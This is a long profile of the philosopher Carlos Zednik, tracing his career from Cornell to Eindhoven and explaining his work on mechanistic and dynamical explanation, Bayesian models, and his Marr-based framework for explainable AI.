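# Carlos Zednik: from explanation in cognitive science to explainable AI

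## Who is Carlos Zednik, and what path led him to Eindhoven?

Carlos Zednik is a philosopher of cognitive science and artificial intelligence at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. He studies what a person has to know about a system, such as a brain or a computer program, to explain what it does. He began with the sciences of the mind, and in the late 2010s he turned to AI systems whose behaviour even their engineers often cannot explain. In *Carlos Zednik*, a short profile by the 4TU.Centre for Engineering Education on a site of the Dutch technical universities, he describes himself as a philosopher with a background in computer science and cognitive science and names the concept of explanation as his main theoretical interest.

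### Cornell, Warwick and Indiana

Zednik told Pauli (2022) that his path "hasn't been linear". Their conversation, *AI4SD Interview with Professor Carlos Zednik*, took place on 30 November 2021 for a British research network on AI in scientific discovery. He took a bachelor's degree in computer science and philosophy at Cornell University, then a master's degree in the philosophy of mind at the University of Warwick. Neither the interview's biography nor his Eindhoven University of Technology profile gives dates for these degrees. He then returned to the United States for a doctorate in the Cognitive Science Program of Indiana University in Bloomington, which combined philosophy with psychology and neuroscience.

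He finished the doctorate in 2011, according to the curriculum vitae of the philosopher Colin Allen, then a professor of cognitive science and of the history and philosophy of science at Indiana. Allen lists Zednik among his doctoral students, so he probably supervised or co-supervised the dissertation. The Eindhoven profile describes it as a study of the philosophical foundations of cognitive science, but neither document gives its title or the other members of the committee. Allen was best known for work on animal minds, and had also written *Moral Machines* (2009), about teaching robots right from wrong, with Wendell Wallach. Cameron Buckner, another of Allen's students, graduated the same year, and Zednik cites Buckner's later work on artificial neural networks in his writing on AI.

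Indiana also gave him a place in a training programme that brought philosophers close to working laboratories. The US National Science Foundation funded it through its Integrative Graduate Education and Research Traineeship (IGERT). Its theme was "brain-body-environment systems", in which behaviour arises from the interaction of a brain, a body and its surroundings rather than from the brain alone. According to IGERT's *Dynamic explanations of phenomena*, Zednik spent a year analysing research then under way at the university. This included dynamical modelling, in which scientists write equations for how a system's state changes over time; systems neuroscience, the study of how neurons work together in circuits; and evolutionary robotics, in which simulated selection designs a robot's controller. He wanted to know what kind of explanation these researchers were giving.

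He answered that in many cases they were giving mechanistic explanations. A mechanistic explanation accounts for something a system does by describing its parts, the operation each part performs, and how the parts and operations fit together. Zednik takes this definition from the philosopher William Bechtel. In a shop's cash register, for example, a scanner enters a price, an adding unit adds it to the sum so far, a memory holds the new sum until the next item arrives, and a display shows it. Someone who knows this can explain why the right total appears and work out what would go wrong if the memory failed. A person who had only watched many purchases might learn to predict the total without knowing how the register works.

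Zednik defended his reading of the Indiana research in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (Zednik 2011), the paper that made his name. He argued against the common view that explanations built on equations of change work by deduction from general laws, and held that some of them describe mechanisms. The journal *Philosophy of Science* received the manuscript in March 2010 and published it in April 2011, with the Cognitive Science Program as the author's address. Zednik acknowledges the IGERT programme's support and thanks both Allen and Randall Beer, who builds very simple simulated creatures to study the origins of cognition. One of the paper's main examples is a model Beer published in 2003, in which a simulated agent with a "brain" of 14 artificial neurons catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds.

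Zednik had been preparing the argument for some time. His contributor page for the collection *Philosophy and Predictive Processing* lists a 2008 conference paper on dynamical models and mechanistic explanations, and another from 2009 on the varieties of dynamicism, the approach to the mind that relies on such models. The page also lists early work that is more psychological. He wrote a 2010 chapter with the cognitive scientists Michael Spivey and Daniel Richardson on the use of space in language and memory. In 2014 he published a paper with Allen and the cognitive scientist David Landy that treats reasoning with symbols as a matter of perception. By the time that paper appeared, he had been in Germany for more than a year.

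### Osnabrück

Zednik went to the University of Osnabrück as a postdoctoral researcher on two fellowships, one from the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) and one from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation. His Eindhoven profile gives no dates for the DAAD fellowship. The Humboldt Foundation lists its fellowship under the programme year 2011, with a start date of 1 October 2012, and names the philosopher Sven Walter of Osnabrück's Institute of Cognitive Science as host. Its keywords for the research include embodied cognition, dynamical systems theory and mechanistic explanation, so Zednik was still working on the questions he had pursued at Indiana.

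At the institute, Zednik found a scientific collaborator in Frank Jäkel. They worked on Bayesian models, which treat perceiving, categorising or deciding as a statistical problem and calculate the best possible solution. They asked how a model of the problem that a mind solves can help researchers find out how the brain solves it. Zednik presented the work at a 2013 symposium, for which *Constraints on Bayesian Explanation*, by Kwisthout, van Rooij and colleagues, gives his address as Osnabrück. Zednik and Jäkel's 2014 paper, *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?*, gives the same address for both of them, and a longer article followed in *Synthese* in 2016.

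They posed that question using a scheme that Zednik has used ever since. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that researchers should analyse any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system does and why, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure it follows, and the implementational level concerns where in the physical system that procedure takes place.

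Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register. The first question is what the machine does, and the answer is that it adds. The second is why it adds rather than multiplies. Shoppers and shopkeepers expect the total to be the same whatever order the goods are rung up in, and they expect a customer who buys nothing to pay nothing. Addition meets both expectations. The third is how it adds. It may work on decimal digits from right to left and carry the tens, or it may work on binary numbers. The last is where this happens, which may be in toothed wheels in an old machine or a chip in a new one. An answer at one level therefore leaves several answers open at the next. Zednik and Jäkel quote Marr's remark that the levels are "coupled, but only loosely" because it makes their question hard, since knowing that a machine adds does not by itself reveal the procedure it uses.

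Zednik told Pauli that as a postdoc in Germany he "slowly drifted away from psychology and neuroscience" towards a science that covers both natural and artificial intelligence. He started with general questions, such as whether machines can think, and later turned to transparency. He said the shift began six or seven years before the interview, which would be around 2014 or 2015.

### Magdeburg

Zednik next became an assistant professor at Otto von Guericke University in Magdeburg. He still used the Osnabrück address in 2014 but was in Magdeburg by about 2017, the year of the collection *Philosophy and Predictive Processing*, whose contributor's page lists the new post. No available record dates the move more precisely. He and a Magdeburg colleague, Sascha Benjamin Fink, contributed a chapter to that collection, again on Bayesian models, which the university's page *PD Dr. Sascha Benjamin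 Fink* lists.

At Magdeburg he belonged to the Philosophy-Neuroscience-Cognition programme, and his research focused more on the brain than his work with Jäkel had. One project examined the standards neuroscientists use to develop, combine and choose between models. Forschungsportal Sachsen-Anhalt's *Models of Mechanisms in Computational Neuroscience* describes it as a collaboration between researchers in Magdeburg, Witten and Warsaw. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the main public funder of academic research in Germany, funded a larger project on the same theme.

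DFG's *Model-Development in Neuroscience* dates this larger project to 2018 to 2022 and describes the problem it addressed. Brain mechanisms have so many components, at scales from molecules to whole regions, that a model including all of them would be useless. Scientists have to choose, and they appeal to two standards. Simplicity concerns how many levels and components a model should include, and in how much detail. Generalisability concerns how many phenomena, individuals and species it should cover. The two can conflict. For the cash register, the questions would be whether an explanation of the total should go down to single transistors, and whether it should hold for one make of till or for all of them. The applicants promised case studies of how neuroscientists strike this balance in practice and guidelines for how they should. That normative aim recurs in Zednik's work on AI.

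He shared the project with two other philosophers, Jens Harbecke of Witten/Herdecke University and Holger Lyre of Magdeburg. Witten/Herdecke's *Model development in the neurosciences* lists Harbecke as project manager and Lyre as partner. DFG's summary of the results, *Modell-Entwicklung in den Neurowissenschaften*, mentions three co-principal investigators without naming them, but they appear to be Harbecke, Lyre and Zednik. The group produced seven journal articles, four other publications, four workshops and software that builds causal models from tables of yes-or-no data. Hannes Boelsen co-wrote two of the listed papers with Zednik and worked with him on the use of explainable AI in scientific discovery.

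One of the principal results in that summary is a framework for judging explanations of AI systems, which has little to do with neurons. Zednik published it from Magdeburg while the project was running. *Solving the Black Box Problem* appeared first as a preprint (Zednik, 2019) and then in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2021. Its subject depends on a difference between the cash register and much of present-day AI. The engineers who design a cash register can answer all of Marr's questions about it, because they chose the task, wrote the procedure and selected the hardware.

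Machine learning is a way of programming in which the developers give up some control over how the program works. They choose the general form of the system, such as a neural network, along with a learning method and data. The computer sets the system's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Zednik's running example, which he borrows from Tomsett and colleagues, is a program that helps a bank decide on loans. It learns how earlier customers' incomes, ages and addresses relate to whether they repaid, and estimates the risk of lending to a new applicant. The developers can look up every parameter and still not understand a particular result, because the parameters interact in complicated ways.

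The black box problem is this difficulty of knowing why a machine-learning system does what it does, or how it works. Zednik compared Pauli's situation with that of a car engine, which a mechanic can open to see what has broken. A rejected applicant may want to know why they were rejected, and a developer may want to know which part of the program to repair. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops techniques for answering such questions.

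### Eindhoven

Zednik probably moved to the university in Eindhoven in the last months of 2020. The DFG lists him as an applicant on the neuroscience project only until September 2020, and the first Eindhoven project on his university profile began on 1 January 2021, but neither record gives a starting date for his Eindhoven post. The biography in Pauli's interview still calls him principal investigator of the German project in November 2021, more than a year after the DFG's end date for his role.

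Zednik was an assistant professor in his first years at Eindhoven, but his current rank is uncertain. He introduced himself to Pauli by that title, and Cursor's *The future of AI*, a June 2023 article in the university's newspaper, uses it too. Umeå University's *#frAIday* (2023) announced a talk that October by an "Assistant Professor for Philosophy of AI". Eindhoven University of Technology's *Zaharah Bukhsh and Carlos Zednik appointed associates* (2024) reports that the university's institute for AI systems invited him to become an associate in April 2024. This is an advisory role for encouraging work across disciplines and carries no academic rank. His university profile gives no title, so he may since have been promoted.

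Zednik works in the Philosophy and Ethics group in the Department of Industrial Engineering and Innovation Sciences. At Magdeburg he worked with philosophers interested in the brain, but at Eindhoven he teaches and works among engineers, all of whom take ethics classes as students. He told Pauli that his role is to help engineers say what it means to make a system transparent. According to a vacancy notice from Eindhoven University of Technology, a doctoral candidate under his supervision would also be affiliated with an Eindhoven Center for Philosophy of AI.

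From October 2021, Zednik managed a European project on AI in law enforcement with Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI. The two also became supervisors of Céline Budding, who came to Eindhoven in 2021 with a master's degree in computational neuroscience from Berlin. Budding studies how to explain the behaviour of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She and Zednik wrote a 2024 conference paper on whether explainable AI needs the kind of models that cognitive scientists build. Zednik also wrote a December 2025 book chapter with Philippe Verreault-Julien on whether the techniques of explainable AI can justify a system's decisions as well as explain them.

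## What did he argue about explaining minds and brains?

Zednik's first major argument, made in his 2011 paper, was that the equations in two dynamical models explain behaviour by describing mechanisms. Most philosophers who wrote about dynamical models thought that they explain behaviour through general laws. Zednik agreed that this holds for the best-known model.

### The received view

In a covering-law explanation, a scientist deduces the phenomenon from a general law and the initial conditions. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out this account in 1948, and Newton's treatment of the moon is a standard example. Given the laws of motion and gravitation, and the positions and speeds of the earth and moon, an astronomer can calculate where the moon will be next month. On this account, explaining an event means showing that someone could have predicted it. The law must also cover cases that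 never happen, such as what the moon would do if it were twice as far away.

Zednik points out that most cognitive scientists do not work like this. When they find a regularity in behaviour, they look for the mechanism that explains it. Dynamicists, who rely on dynamical models, looked like the exception. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, argued that some of their models fit the covering-law account better than the mechanistic one. A decade later, Joel Walmsley claimed that dynamicists in general aim at covering-law explanations. Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, listed dynamical explanation as an alternative to the mechanistic styles. Zednik calls the covering-law reading the "received view" and traces its influence to one example.

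### The finger model

The example is a model of finger movements that Haken, Kelso and Bunz published in 1985. A person moves both index fingers from side to side in time with a metronome. At low speeds two patterns are stable. In the in-phase pattern the fingers point inwards together, then outwards together. In the anti-phase pattern both point left, then both point right, like windscreen wipers. If the metronome speeds up past a critical rate, a person who began in anti-phase switches to in-phase without meaning to.

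One equation captures this:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is the phase difference between the fingers, which is 0° for in-phase and 180° for anti-phase movement. The numbers a and b are positive, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster.

A pattern can last only if φ stops changing, so the right-hand side has to be zero. It is zero at both 0° and 180°, whatever the speed. A lasting pattern must also survive small disturbances, which it does if the right-hand side slopes downwards there, because a small increase in φ then makes φ fall again and a small decrease makes it rise. The slope is −a cos φ − 4b cos 2φ. At 0° this equals −a − 4b, which is always negative, so in-phase movement is stable at every speed. At 180° it equals a − 4b, which is negative only if b/a is greater than 0.25. Below that value, even a small disturbance pushes the fingers out of anti-phase.

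The equation also shows which pattern the fingers will settle into from a given start. If b/a is 0.5, the right-hand side is also zero at two unstable points, 120° and 240°. Fingers that start between them settle into anti-phase, and fingers that start anywhere else settle into in-phase. As the movement speeds up, the two unstable points move toward 180° and meet there when b/a reaches 0.25. A person who then slows down stays in-phase, since that pattern never lost its stability. The model therefore predicts a switch when the fingers speed up but none when they slow down.

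Zednik grants that this is a covering-law explanation. A researcher who knows the speed and the starting position can deduce from the equation which pattern will follow. The equation also covers what would happen if someone knocked a finger off its rhythm. It is very general, since versions of it describe animal gaits, speech and the coordination of two people's movements.

This raises what Zednik calls the "mere description" worry. The quantities in the equation are observable features of the movement, and none refers to a nerve or a muscle. Such a law may summarise the behaviour without explaining it, much as a falling barometer allows someone to predict a storm but does not explain it. Defenders of dynamical models reply that the equation also covers imaginary cases. Zednik finds this insufficient. The equation works because two moving fingers behave like a pair of coupled oscillators,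 but it does not show why they do, or which other systems would. A description of the nerves and muscles could show this. He allows that a pluralist may accept covering-law explanations as genuine, but anyone else who holds the received view has to answer the worry.

### Two models that describe mechanisms

Zednik starts from the observation that mathematics is a language. Equations can represent a law, a mechanism or, in his example, a neighbour's pet iguana, depending on how the scientist interprets the symbols. Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen had already shown that equations can help scientists study a mechanism. In their example, biologists described the molecules behind the daily rhythms of fruit flies, then used equations to work out how those molecules behave over time. Zednik made the stronger claim that equations can themselves describe a mechanism's parts, operations and organisation.

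His first case is a model of a mistake that infants make. An adult repeatedly hides a toy at place A, and the infant reaches for it there. The adult then hides the toy at place B in full view, but infants between 7 and 12 months old often reach for A again. Jean Piaget thought they did not yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions. Esther Thelen and her colleagues doubted this, partly because small changes in the situation can remove the error. Infants make it less often if the two hiding places look different or if an adult holds the infant upright (van Eck, 2018, *Rethinking the explanatory power of dynamical models in cognitive science*).

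Thelen's group modelled the infant's planning of movements as a field in which each point stands for a place to reach. Activation rises and falls across the field, and neighbouring points excite or inhibit one another. The infant reaches for a place when activation at its point passes a threshold. The input to the field is a sum of three terms:

S(x, t) = S_task(x, t) + S_specific(x, t) + S_memory(x, t)

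The task term represents the fixed layout, such as the distance and appearance of the containers. The specific term represents the adult's cue on that trial. The memory term represents earlier reaches and grows with repetition, so after several reaches to A it can outweigh a new cue to B. Another parameter controls how strongly the points affect one another, and changing it lets the model reproduce the behaviour of older infants, who reach correctly.

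Walmsley had counted this model as a covering-law explanation because it consists of an equation from which researchers deduce predictions. Zednik replies that the form of the description does not settle what kind of explanation the model gives. Besides yielding predictions, the model breaks reaching down into simpler operations and shows how they combine. He compares it to a flow chart, or to what other philosophers call a mechanism sketch, an outline with details still to be filled in. Thelen's group intended to look for brain areas that might contain such a field.

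Zednik's more detailed case is Beer's simulated agent, which catches circles and avoids diamonds. It has seven sensory neurons, five neurons in between and two that drive its movement. Fourteen equations describe the neurons, and two more describe the agent's horizontal position and the object's fall. The agent scans each object by moving from side to side beneath it before catching or avoiding it. Simulated evolution produced this scanning without any instruction from Beer, and nobody can identify it just by reading the 16 equations.

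To explain the scanning, Beer divided the system into the embodied brain, which turns what the agent senses into movement, and the environment, which turns that movement into new sensory input. For each position of the object, he calculated the velocity at which the agent would eventually settle if its input stayed constant. He then plotted the agent's actual paths over this map. The neurons take time to respond, so the agent sometimes crosses a region that favours the opposite direction before it can turn round. If it stays there long enough, it reverses, and the scanning consists of a series of these overshoots and reversals.

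Zednik finds all the elements of a mechanistic explanation here: two parts, an operation for each, and an account of how they interact. Beer also showed, at a lower level, that the contributions of four of the middle neurons add up to roughly the behaviour of the whole brain during trials with circles. The explanation also gives some control over the agent, since changing the size of certain regions on the map makes the agent catch or avoid objects more often.

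### Mechanisms beyond the brain

If Beer's explanation is mechanistic, one component of the mechanism lies outside the agent. Zednik supported this with the philosopher Carl Craver's rule that a mechanism includes everything relevant to the phenomenon being explained, and nothing else. The brain may be enough to explain how the agent turns input into movement, but scanning depends on how each movement changes the next input, so its mechanism has to include the environment. Zednik called this an extended mechanism. Bechtel disagreed. He accepted that mechanisms of social behaviour can include the surroundings, but placed those of mental phenomena inside the mind or brain. Zednik thought that research on the role of the body and environment in cognition had undermined this distinction.

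The brain and environment constantly influence each other. Andy Clark, Michael Wheeler and others had argued that this feedback makes it hard to say what any one part contributes, and so threatens mechanistic explanation. Zednik answers that Beer's map avoids this difficulty by showing what the brain would do if the environment, which is always changing, held still. This is a good answer for a simulated creature whose equations are all known, but it is less certain for a real brain. Zednik concedes that nobody knows how far Beer's methods will extend to larger and more realistic systems.

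### The debate that followed

Some critics thought Zednik had drawn his contrast too sharply. Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, agrees that the infant and agent models describe mechanisms, but argues that they also yield predictions, so Zednik should not have concluded that they are mechanistic "rather than" law-based. For Gervais, every dynamical model infers behaviour from some regularity, and some also describe a mechanism because their variables represent its parts and activities. This corrects Zednik's wording but does not affect his main claim, since the received view fails if even one dynamical model explains by describing a mechanism.

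Gervais reports an objection from Nir Fresco, who accepted that Beer's explanation is mechanistic but denied that it belongs to "dynamicism proper". Gervais thinks this turns a question about scientific practice into one about labels. But he agrees with Fresco that some test is needed to tell the two kinds of model apart, or every dynamical model will count as mechanistic.

Van Eck's challenge concerning the infant model is more serious. Van Eck argues that the model explains the error by citing a cause, the memory of earlier reaches, and the conditions under which that cause makes a difference. These conditions include the infant's posture and the look of the containers, which van Eck does not regard as parts of any mechanism. Knowledge of the brain could help confirm the explanation without being part of it. Meyer's *The Non-mechanistic Option* (2020) also uses the finger and infant models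 to defend explanations without mechanisms.

In *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, Povich replies on the mechanists' behalf that some mechanistic explanations refer to the surroundings on which a mechanism depends, and he places both of Zednik's cases in this group. He thus differs from Zednik, who treated the environment in Beer's model as a working part of the mechanism and not merely as its setting. Beer's model is still the stronger of Zednik's two examples, because Beer assigned each operation to a definite part of the system, whereas Thelen's group had only planned to look for the parts.

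Other mechanists went further than Zednik. Povich reports that David Kaplan and Craver think the finger model explains nothing unless it includes the internal causes of the movement. Gervais disagrees, arguing that a model without a mechanism can still help scientists understand how a system will behave. Zednik takes no final position on this in his paper. He shows that the "mere description" worry does not apply to some dynamical models, and leaves defenders of the others to answer it.

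### Reverse-engineering the mind

The same worry applies to Bayesian models, which Zednik studied with Frank Jäkel. A model that calculates the best possible solution to a mental task often predicts what people do, but it may not show how they do it. In their 2016 paper, *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, they treat such a model as only the first step. It belongs to Marr's computational level, and researchers then use it to form hypotheses at the two lower levels, about the procedure people follow and its place in the brain.

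Their main illustration is an imaginary experiment in which a participant sorts white bars into two categories, A and B, with half the bars in each. The lengths are normally distributed in both categories, with a mean of 10 cm for A, a mean of 12 cm for B, and a standard deviation of 1 cm for each. Because the categories overlap, nobody can sort every bar correctly.

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a bar of length x belongs to category B:

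p(B|x) = p(x|B) · p(B) / p(x)

A 12 cm bar is about 7.4 times as likely to turn up in category B as in category A. Since the categories are equally common, the probability that the bar belongs to B is 7.4/8.4, or about 0.88. At 11 cm the two categories are equally probable, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule is to answer "A" below 11 cm and "B" above it. Even a participant who followed this rule perfectly would be wrong about 16% of the time.

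Real participants usually do worse. Their answers change gradually around 11 cm instead of switching abruptly, and they may favour one category. Researchers then adjust the model, which Zednik and Jäkel call "tweaking". The researchers may assume that the participant sees lengths imprecisely, that short bars are more common outside the laboratory, or that a left-handed participant finds the left button easier to press. They may also accept that the participant's behaviour is not optimal.

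A model that fits the participant's behaviour doesn't show which procedure their brain uses. The brain might calculate the probability of each category and the expected cost of each answer, or it might compare each bar with a remembered length of 11 cm without calculating probabilities. Both procedures give the same answers. Some neuroscientists have overlooked this. Zednik and Jäkel quote a 2006 paper in which Wei Ji Ma and colleagues infer from near-optimal behaviour that neurons represent probabilities. In their 2014 paper, Zednik and Jäkel had rejected that inference as "Bayesian Realism". They had also rejected the opposite view, that Bayesian models only describe and predict behaviour, because it gives researchers no systematic way to move on to the lower levels.

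Their alternative draws on Herbert Simon, who described scientific discovery as a search through a space of possible solutions. Any function can be computed by infinitely many algorithms, so researchers need rules of thumb to decide which to consider. One is to suppose that the brain performs the same calculation the researchers used to write down the model. In the bar experiment, this could lead to either procedure, depending on how they wrote the model. They can then test that procedure, for instance by changing how common each category is or the penalty for each mistake, and checking whether the participant adjusts as predicted.

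Researchers can also borrow from computer science. Adam Sanborn and colleagues compared three algorithms from artificial intelligence and statistics as accounts of how people learn categories. The evidence favoured particle filtering, which handles items one at a time, partly because people's judgements depend on the order in which they see the items. Particle filtering is one of a family of methods that draw random samples. These methods led József Fiser and colleagues to propose that much of the neural firing that occurs without a stimulus might be samples that represent what the brain expects before it receives any evidence. Neuroscientists had long regarded this firing as noise.

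### Three objections and some admitted limits

Zednik and Jäkel use this account to answer three objections to Bayesian cognitive science. Matthew Jones and Bradley Love had warned in 2011 that it risked a return to behaviourism, because its supporters seemed to think they could explain the mind without studying its mechanisms. Zednik and Jäkel call this a straw man, since many supporters do propose hypotheses about algorithms and the brain. But they admit the complaint is partly true. Explanations that cover several levels exist for vision, simple perceptual decisions and category learning, but few exist for more complex thought.

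Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis had objected that researchers can adjust a Bayesian model to fit almost any result, which makes it an unfalsifiable "just-so story". Zednik and Jäkel reply that different adjustments suggest different hypotheses about the lower levels, which experiments can test. If a participant's answers change gradually around 11 cm, for example, one researcher may attribute this to imprecise vision and another to a faulty way of choosing. The reply works only where someone has run such tests. It also defends the choice between adjustments better than it defends the original model, because tests can rule out any one algorithm without refuting the claim that people approximate the best solution.

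Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had complained that "optimal" and "rational" lose their meaning if researchers can redefine the task until almost any behaviour qualifies. Zednik and Jäkel give up the claim that people are rational, arguing that researchers do not need it to discover mechanisms. In their view, the best possible solution is a useful point of comparison, and a search that starts from it may well end with a procedure that is far from optimal. They add that human rationality still matters for economics, law and ethics, and they acknowledge that leading Bayesians have contradicted one another about whether they mean to defend it.

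Zednik and Jäkel also acknowledge that no agreed standard determines which adjustment or rule of thumb to use, and that the choice reflects researchers' training, tools and colleagues. Two teams could start from the same behaviour and arrive at conflicting explanations. Most of the rules of thumb help scientists think of a hypothesis but provide no evidence that it is true. Zednik and Jäkel think the strategy is more likely to reveal a varied collection of mechanisms than a single "Bayesian brain", and that only further research can show how well it works.

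## How did an account of explaining minds become a framework for explaining AI?

Zednik gives practical reasons for turning to AI. He told Pauli in 2021 that one of his research projects had been ending as excitement about AI grew, and that he wanted to work on something new. His computer science degree let him follow what the engineers were doing and where they had trouble, and people seemed to like what he wrote about it. His papers also suggest a theoretical reason. He thought explaining a machine-learning system is much like explaining the behaviour of a person or an animal. In both cases, a system turns inputs into outputs, and nobody knows exactly how.

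### A test for machine intelligence

He used this likeness in a short paper for a 2017 conference, *Will Machine Learning Yield Machine Intelligence?* (2018), which proposes a criterion of intelligence called Algorithmic Similarity. A computer meets this criterion by running algorithms similar to those in human brains. Behaving like a person is not enough, because the match has to reach Marr's algorithmic level.

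Applying the criterion requires finding out which algorithm a machine-learning system has acquired, and the black box problem makes that difficult. Zednik looked to explainable AI for the evidence. Even without it, he argued that such systems will eventually acquire algorithms like ours because they learn from the real world and operate in it. He admits in a note that this gives experience a very large role. The argument also fits poorly with his work on Bayesian models, where he and Jäkel had stressed that infinitely many algorithms can compute the same function. A brain and a computer could therefore learn the same task from the same world and still perform it using different algorithms.

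Zednik acknowledges that some philosophers will reject the criterion. John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for arranging symbols, without understanding a word. Anyone persuaded by this "Chinese Room" argument thinks that running the right algorithm does not make a machine intelligent.

### From a recipe to a framework

The 2017 paper lacked a way to tell when someone had succeeded in explaining a machine-learning system. Zednik's next paper, *Solving the Black Box Problem*, supplied one. He posted the first draft in March 2019 with the subtitle "A General-Purpose Recipe for Explainable Artificial Intelligence", and in it he promised a step-by-step procedure for making computing systems transparent. He later replaced the recipe with a "normative framework", a set of standards for judging whether an explanation succeeds. The new term describes the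 paper better, because the paper gives engineers no procedure to follow.

He also became more careful about the law. In the draft, he wrote that rejected loan applicants who cannot learn what counted against them "cannot exercise" their right to explanation under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the revised preprint, he wrote that they "might not be able to" and cited Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who deny that the regulation contains such a right.

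In the preprint's abstract, Zednik named Marr as the model for the framework. In the published abstract, he instead models it on "accounts of explanation in cognitive science" and adds that a good answer should allow people to perform their roles.

### Opaque to whom?

Zednik starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations in physics and biology. By his definition, a system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Humphreys did not explain that phrase. Zednik takes an element to be something like a step between input and output, and counts it as relevant if the person can cite it to explain another step or the final result.

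On this definition, a system is opaque only relative to a person, so the same system can be opaque to one person and transparent to another. Which elements are relevant also depends on the person. One person may explain a computer's behaviour by the magnetisation of its hardware, another by strings of binary digits, and a third by the goal that those digits represent. Zednik regards all three explanations as legitimate, but they are not equally useful to everyone. He concludes that there are many black box problems rather than one.

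Zednik considers only post hoc explanation, in which someone analyses a system after it has been built. Other researchers try to avoid the problem by building systems that people can understand from the start. He told Pauli that there was a big debate about whether this makes the systems less accurate. He accepted that a much simpler system can sometimes do almost the same job, but he was interested in tools for the complex ones.

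Zednik also takes from Tomsett and colleagues a list of six roles people play around the loan program, and uses it to work out who needs which knowledge. Operators are the bank tellers who enter an applicant's details and receive the result. Executors are the back-office staff who decide whether to lend. The applicant is the decision-subject, and the earlier customers whose records were used to train the program are data-subjects. Creators build and maintain the program, and examiners, such as regulators, check it.

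Each of them needs to know something different and can fail without it. A teller who enters the date of birth in the wrong format will get a meaningless result. An executor who does not know that 0.794 means high risk cannot make a sensible decision. A regulator who cannot tell whether the program associates foreign birth with risk will miss discrimination.

### Four questions

Zednik uses Marr's levels to sort these needs into four questions.

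| Question | Marr's level | An answer for the loan program | Who mainly asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Computational | The risk value it gives for each combination of income, date of birth and address | Operators |
| Why does it do that? | Computational | The pattern among real borrowers that it has learned, such as a link between low income and missed payments | Executors, examiners, data-subjects, decision-subjects |
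| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | The steps and internal categories that lead from the details to the risk value | Creators |
| Where does it do it? | Implementational | The hardware that carries out each step | Creators, and occasionally others |

The difference between "what" and "why" is easy to miss because both questions belong to the same level. Zednik writes *f* for the rule that takes the system from an input state to an output state, and *f′* for the regularity that connects the corresponding things in the world, here people's circumstances and their record of repayment. Specifying *f* answers the what-question. Answering the why-question requires showing that *f* corresponds to *f′*, which means studying the world rather than the inside of the machine. Marr's explanation of why a cash register adds also gave a reason to approve of the machine, but when a system has learned its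 own rule, the answer may be a reason to object to it.

This division also affects what a bank owes an applicant. Zednik argues that the GDPR concerns why-questions, and he thinks this is justified because the personal data belong to the applicant, while the data structures and procedures that process them belong to the bank.

Zednik gives two cases in which people other than hardware engineers might ask where-questions. Investigators of a fatal crash may have to recover data from a self-driving car that no longer works. Customers whose records are "in the cloud" may want to know which country's laws apply to them.

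Other researchers have brought Marr's levels to machine learning. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, recommended them as a common vocabulary for researchers who kept repeating the same debates. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that without some interpretation, a researcher applying the levels to a trained network can say only that its lists of numbers are its representations and its calculation is its algorithm, which is true but trivial. Zednik makes a similar point about how-questions. He thinks it is rarely useful to cite individual parameters, and that developers need to find the more abstract categories the system has learned.

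### Judging the techniques of 2018

Zednik then applies the questions to techniques that were new when he wrote. One is the input heatmap, which highlights the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation is one way to make a heatmap. It works backwards from a neural network's output one layer at a time, estimating how much each unit contributed to activity in the following layer, until it reaches the individual pixels of the input image.

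Heatmaps give a detailed answer to the what-question. If the loan program reports an implausibly high risk, a heatmap can show the teller that the date of birth mattered a great deal and the surname hardly at all, so the teller can check the date first. Hackers can use the same information to design inputs that look normal to a person but that the system gets badly wrong.

A person can use a heatmap to answer the why-question only if they can recognise what it highlights. When a network correctly reads a handwritten 2, the highlighted pixels may look like a 2. Zednik contrasts this with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. The photographs of friendly tanks all showed sunny weather and those of enemy tanks all showed cloud, so the network sorted them by the weather. Its answers were correct and a description of what it did would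 have raised no suspicion, but a heatmap would probably have highlighted the clouds.

Machine-learning systems often detect patterns too subtle for anyone to recognise in this way. For these patterns, Zednik suggests falling back on techniques such as LIME, which approximates the system's behaviour with a much simpler formula. The formula holds only for a limited range of inputs, and he warns that it may misrepresent the system.

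Feature detectors help answer how-questions. A feature detector is a unit or group of units that responds reliably to some feature, is the only part of the network to do so, and significantly affects the output. David Bau and colleagues looked for such units in networks that generate pictures of scenes such as churches. When they switched off the units for trees, the trees disappeared and the picture quality did not drop. They removed unwanted textures in the same way. If the units are also concentrated in one part of a specialised chip, finding them answers the where-question too.

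Zednik imagines that the loan program has an internal category that roughly matches foolhardiness. The program might place an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme in this category, although a bank employee would notice nothing unusual. A developer who found the category could change its effect on the result.

Often there is no such small group of units, because the network spreads the information over a whole layer. Diagnostic classifiers can help in these cases. Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) while reading them from left to right. They considered two strategies. A recursive strategy finishes each bracket before using its value:

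2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1

A cumulative strategy keeps a running total and reverses the signs inside a bracket that follows a minus:

5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1

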